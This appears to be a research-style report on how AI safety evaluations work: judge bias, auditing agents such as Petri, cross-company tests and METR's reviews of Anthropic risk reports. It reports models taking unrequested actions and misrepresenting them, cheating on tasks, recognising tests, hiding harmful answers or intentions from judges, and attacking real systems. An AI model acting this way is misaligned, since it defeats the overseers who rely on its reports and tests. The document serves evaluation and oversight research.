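### When a model learns from its judge

Developers often train a new model on answers that a stronger model wrote. The new model can pick up the stronger model's habits, and a judge related to the stronger model may then reward them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students' answers against each other.

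The researchers' leakage score measures how much more often a teacher picks its own student as the winner than the two teachers pick that student on average, as a percentage of that average. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, each teacher would pick its own student in about 62% of contests, and the other teacher would pick that student in 38%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, was close to zero.

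The score fell as the link between the judge and the source of the training answers became weaker:

| Source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| A model from the same family and series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

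The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' writing, so recognition doesn't explain the effect. Style probably explains part of it, because the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style.

Li and colleagues measured general quality and found more leakage on subjective questions than on questions with a definite answer. Safety verdicts are often subjective, so leakage may affect them too, but the experiment didn't test this. The results do show why an evaluator needs to know where a model's training data came from, because a judge from another company offers little protection if the tested model learned from that company's answers.

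A developer can also train a model by rewarding the answers a judge prefers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this produced a leakage score of only 5.2%. Leakage could matter more in safety training, where a model can avoid a penalty either by no longer giving harmful answers or by giving harmful answers of a kind the judge doesn't catch.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge misses a tenth of these, so it reports 9%. Training the model against this judge might cut the harmful answers the judge catches to 1% of all answers but raise those it misses from 1% to 3%. The judge would then report a fall from 9% to 1%, when the true rate had fallen only from 10% to 4%. Google saw a similar result when it accidentally penalized a model's reasoning. Testing with a judge that wasn't used in training would help, provided it doesn't miss the same kinds of harmful answers.

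### Models that run a whole audit

Language models can now carry out parts of an evaluation beyond scoring. An automated auditing agent invents a situation, questions the model under test and passes the transcript to a judge. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used auditing agent, as free software in October 2025.

A run starts with a seed, a person's short instruction on what to investigate, such as whether a model working as an accountant would help its manager hide a loss. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor model then turns the seed into a detailed scenario and talks to the tested model over many turns. When the tested model tries to use software, the auditor makes up the results. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript against a rubric.

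Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each used every seed on every tested model, producing 362 transcripts per model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per tested model. These scores are far from independent because they come from only 181 situations.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, rarely helping with misuse or deceiving users, while Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. The panel of judges included Claude Opus 4.5 itself and a model closely related to GPT-5.2, but no model closely related to Grok 4. This doesn't prove favouritism, and Gemini 3 Pro was also a judge but didn't come top. Anthropic's researchers also read Grok 4's transcripts and found that it often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them. But Anthropic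 gave no figure for how often people agreed with the judges.

The tested models often recognised that they were in a test. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that made the auditor revise implausible messages. Among Claude models, these changes reduced spoken signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. They also made some temptations so subtle that models missed them, which could make a model look better behaved than it is.

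In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor instructions, software tools and code from ordinary use. Their measure of how well the tests passed for real work rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated about as often as before, so in that experiment the unrealistic tests do not seem to have hidden much cheating.

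### Who is the evaluator when Claude audits Claude?

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. When an older Claude model questions and scores a newer one, Anthropic is still evaluating its own model. Its staff choose the seeds, the auditor and the judge, decide which transcripts to read, and write the system card. The older model can't refuse to endorse the report or publish its own.

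When a company uses one of its models to audit that model's successor, it is assessing itself. The two models probably share much of their training, so the auditor may not test the situations in which its successor misbehaves. Anthropic's pre-release auditing missed the behaviour behind Claude's attacks on real systems, but it isn't clear whether Petri never created a situation that would trigger it or a judge misclassified what happened.

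In May 2026, Anthropic gave control of Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said this would keep the tool independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs now develops it with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute, which had already used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic can no longer quietly drop a seed that makes its models look bad from the standard set. But any developer can still choose its own seeds and judges when it runs the tool, so system cards that mention Petri need to include who ran it and with what settings.

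### Which remedies help?

Using a judge from another company removes the most direct form of self-preference and costs almost nothing extra. It does less to reduce errors that the two models share, and it may fail if the tested model learned from the other company's model.

A panel of different models dilutes one judge's bias. If one of three judges undercounts a model's harmful answers by 30% and the others are accurate, the average is only 10% too low. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested panels on image captions. All 12 judges favoured their own captions, and some favoured those of related models, but a combination of judges showed less bias. But a panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make, and it may hide which judge disagreed. Publishing each judge's scores separately would let readers see whether a model scored higher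 with judges related to it.

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is a sensible but limited safeguard. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the summary labelled with their own name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise reports that such labels can bias a judge in either direction. But the writing style remains after the name is removed, and it may also bias the judge. Li and colleagues paraphrased answers before judging, but this did not reduce the bias in a test against human verdicts.

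Human spot checks are the best protection against errors that all the models share. People need to read transcripts that the judges passed, as well as those they flagged, to find missed harm. If 2% of the passed transcripts were harmful, a person would have to read about 150 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. The person checking also needs the right expertise, since a layperson might accept the same wrong drug dose that the judge did.

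Human labels can also help correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues compared how often a judge wrongly chose a related model's answer with how often it wrongly chose the other answer. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points, much more than any change to the judge's instructions did.

Publishing the judge's prompt and exact version lets others repeat the scoring and notice when a developer changes judges between models. It also helps developers train against the judge, which is why MLCommons keeps its panel of judges secret. As a compromise, a developer could give the details to an outside auditor before the test and publish them when the judge is no longer in use. The developer would then have to commit to a judge before seeing its verdicts, and readers could eventually check the choice.

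## Do different evaluators reach the same verdict?

Evaluators rarely examine the same model or claim closely enough for anyone to compare their findings. In the few cases since 2025 where they did, they mostly agreed that the risk was low but disagreed about how well the evidence supported that conclusion.

### Two developers test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

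Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on the main findings of their joint alignment tests. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, such as o3 and the Claude 4 models, resisted jailbreaks better than chat models such as GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

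An automated judge's mistakes can distort a comparison between models, as happened in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests. The test used 60 questions from areas that OpenAI's policies prohibit, each in about 20 disguised versions, and the judge scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that the judge's mistakes explained most of the gap. In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the judge marked this as a failure.

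The scoring method made such mistakes matter more, because it counted only the 10% of attempts that the judge rated most harmful. Suppose a model answered all 1,200 attempts safely, but the judge wrongly gave 3% of the answers the maximum score for harm. Those 36 answers would be among the 120 that counted, so the model's score would fall from a perfect 1.0 to 0.7.

OpenAI could have published its rival's lower score without comment, so the correction is some evidence that competition did not distort its report. Another test probably favoured Claude because OpenAI reused prompts that red-teamers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. Claude did better than o3 on this test, but might have done worse on prompts that had already worked against Claude.

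These models were already public, so the exchange could not affect their release. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely matched its existing research priorities, and it valued the tests on less familiar subjects, such as whistleblowing. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but had launched that model before the two companies published their results.

### Outsiders review OpenAI's worst-case tests

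OpenAI sought outside advice before it released gpt-oss, a downloadable model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, training one version on biological threats, with web browsing, and another on hacking exercises. The outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. The early results they saw came from a different model, o4-mini.

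The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting with questions that were not available online. It declined three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons:

- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to give the model several attempts at every task and keep the best. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
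- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, in its risk thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to test whether an open model could answer questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions used in its tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

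These are reasonable answers, but only more testing could show whether extra attempts would have helped.

METR (2025) had made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted and METR counted eight, apparently because METR considered one only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for when OpenAI would rate a model's dangerous abilities as "High". OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement and later said that it had registered thresholds internally, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge the quality of the tests but not whether the model had come close to the thresholds.

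The rules of the review also made a long delay unlikely. The reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and their task did not include judging whether to release the model. Afterwards, OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and the confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

SecureBio also ran its own tests and found that the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss generally did better on biological tasks than DeepSeek R1, the strongest downloadable model then available to it for comparison, but worse than OpenAI's o3. This suggested that the release might make dangerous help more widely available. During the review, two more downloadable models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them and concluded that it did not significantly advance what people could already download.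 SecureBio's result could still be correct, but the decision now depended on a comparison that OpenAI had made alone.

### METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR had read the unredacted report and an internal review, seen sample test data and asked staff questions.

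Anthropic had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions, as Google's accidental penalty showed. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor.

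METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers.

METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that was not available before the model's release.

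Opus 4.6 also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment did not catch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* describes 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though METR did not test or check the two models in quite the same way. METR answered "Uncertain" to Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

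Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

METR's sharpest criticism came in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three initially said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly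 answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

Even 16 clear answers would have proved little, because the lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If everyone had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also points out that employees may have felt pressure to change a worrying answer in a follow-up conversation, though METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case.

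METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the company's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report.

### Did any of these findings stop a release?

None of these findings is known to have delayed a release. METR's reviews and the exchange between the two companies concerned models that people were already using. The gpt-oss review came early enough to affect the decision to release, but it changed only the tests and the paper.

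Outside findings had their clearest effect when Anthropic issued a correction about training pressure. It later published how it had dealt with such pressure in several models and suggested steps to reduce it in future ones. Developers have also overruled outsiders, most clearly when OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. METR later reviewed one section of the report.

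### What explains the disagreements?

Evaluators testing the same model sometimes compare it with different models, so their conclusions could differ. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, while OpenAI also included two newer models.

Evaluators can also reach different answers when they use different methods to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive help, such as software that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. Both still concluded that the model was too limited to pose much risk of sabotage.

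Scoring rules can have a much larger effect. eWeek (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the longest task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at that length. Two evaluators scoring the same transcripts could therefore publish estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20.

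Evaluators may also agree on the risk but disagree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic did in October 2026. That disagreement could matter more than one about an exact score, because companies are supposed to act when a model crosses a threshold.

It is harder to tell how much evaluators' interests affect their verdicts. Anthropic followed up on the survey answers that suggested higher risk, not the reassuring ones, so it could correct only answers that overstated the risk. The miscounted answer also favoured the company. Neither fact proves a motive, since a company has good reason to investigate alarming answers first. OpenAI corrected an error that had made its competitor look worse.

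### When does agreement count as evidence?

If a developer's records are wrong, an auditor who relies on them will probably repeat the error. Anthropic estimated how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 than its predecessor, and METR used the estimate to help judge how capable the model was. METR could not verify the estimate, so an error in it could have misled both organisations.

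Suppose a developer's tests find nothing wrong, but there is still a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault. An auditor who only rereads the same results and agrees with the developer leaves that chance at 10%. An auditor who runs a separate test, with an 80% chance of finding any fault the developer missed, provides much better evidence. If that test also finds nothing and never gives false alarms, the chance of a serious fault falls to

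(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates checking a developer's work from testing a model by different methods. A reviewer who only reads about a test can notice that it measures general biology knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs it. Rerunning the test can reveal those errors, but not a weakness in the test's design.

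The UK AI Security Institute's support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating is more convincing than a review of OpenAI's paperwork would have been, because the institute attacked its own network. OpenAI and outside investigators from METR and Redwood released two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face in the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), but the accounts were less independent than they appeared because the investigators had worked mainly from OpenAI's transcripts.

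### How much does a second evaluator add?

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults and each of two evaluators misses 20% of them. The share that both miss depends on how strongly their misses are correlated. If each misses a share *p* and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.20, this is 0.04 + 0.16*r*.

| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss | Extra faults the second evaluator finds |
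|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 (they miss the same faults) | 20 | 0 |

A less skilled second evaluator can therefore be the better choice. If the first evaluator missed 20% of the faults, a second who independently missed 40% would leave 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% undiscovered. A second evaluator as skilled as the first, but whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would leave 12%. An independent evaluator who missed 60% would also leave 12%.

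Two evaluators with the same access and methods are likely to miss the same things. If both run simulated tests on a finished model, it could fool them both by recognising the tests. Someone who reads records of ordinary use might notice the behaviour, even if they are no better at writing tests. METR's own tasks similarly revealed cheating that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR also advised Anthropic to use several different language models for important automated reviews, so that problems one model tends to miss would matter less. However, judges from different companies can also share errors.

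Comparing two evaluators' lists of faults does not reliably show how many faults both missed. Biologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same method can be applied to faults, but it assumes independent searches, so it underestimates the total when the evaluators share a blind spot. Suppose a model has 100 faults, each evaluator finds 80, and the correlation between their results is 0.5. About 72 faults will be on both lists, so the evaluators will have found 88 different faults and missed 12. The method would estimate a total of 80 × 80 ÷ 72, or about 89, which implies that they missed only one.

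A better check is to train a model to have known faults and see which ones each evaluator misses. Anthropic has tried this with its own auditing methods, but METR thought the planted faults were too common and too easy to trigger to show whether auditors would catch subtle ones.

### Four roles compared

The evaluators in the table differ in more than access, and the examples show what each role has done or cost in particular cases.

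| | Developer | Outside auditor | Red-teamer | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, checkpoints and training records | From public queries to unredacted reports and internal transcripts | Usually the model with its safeguards on | The request, the answer and a rubric |
| Cost | Low for another run of an existing test | About $400,000 in computing credits for METR's investigation at OpenAI | $55,000 in prizes for Anthropic's public test, plus about 3,700 hours of participants' time | About $18 to grade 3,000 short answers with GPT-4o |
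| Speed | Can run quick tests during training | About four to ten weeks for METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports | Minutes to many hours to break a model in Gray Swan's first contest | Far faster than people, who would need about 100 hours for 3,000 answers |
| Main incentive | To release and sell the model | To keep its access and its reputation | A salary, a prize or a publication | None, but the person who chooses it may have one |
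| Typical error | Missing problems that nobody tested for, as Anthropic did before Claude attacked real systems | Relying on figures it can't verify, such as Anthropic's computing estimate | Leaving kinds of attack untried, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022 | Misreading unusual answers, such as lawful advice to a prejudiced landlord |
| Freedom to publish | Wide, including freedom to leave out many results | Set by contract | Little in confidential bounties, more for uninvited researchers | None; whoever runs the test decides |
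| Claim it can best support | When and how a behaviour arose in training | Whether the evidence supports a developer's claim | That a particular attack works | How models compare on the same test, if the judge's errors are known and similar for each |

An auditor's freedom to publish can vary even with the same developer. In early 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's reviews but did not use it. By October, Anthropic could no longer veto METR's conclusions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.
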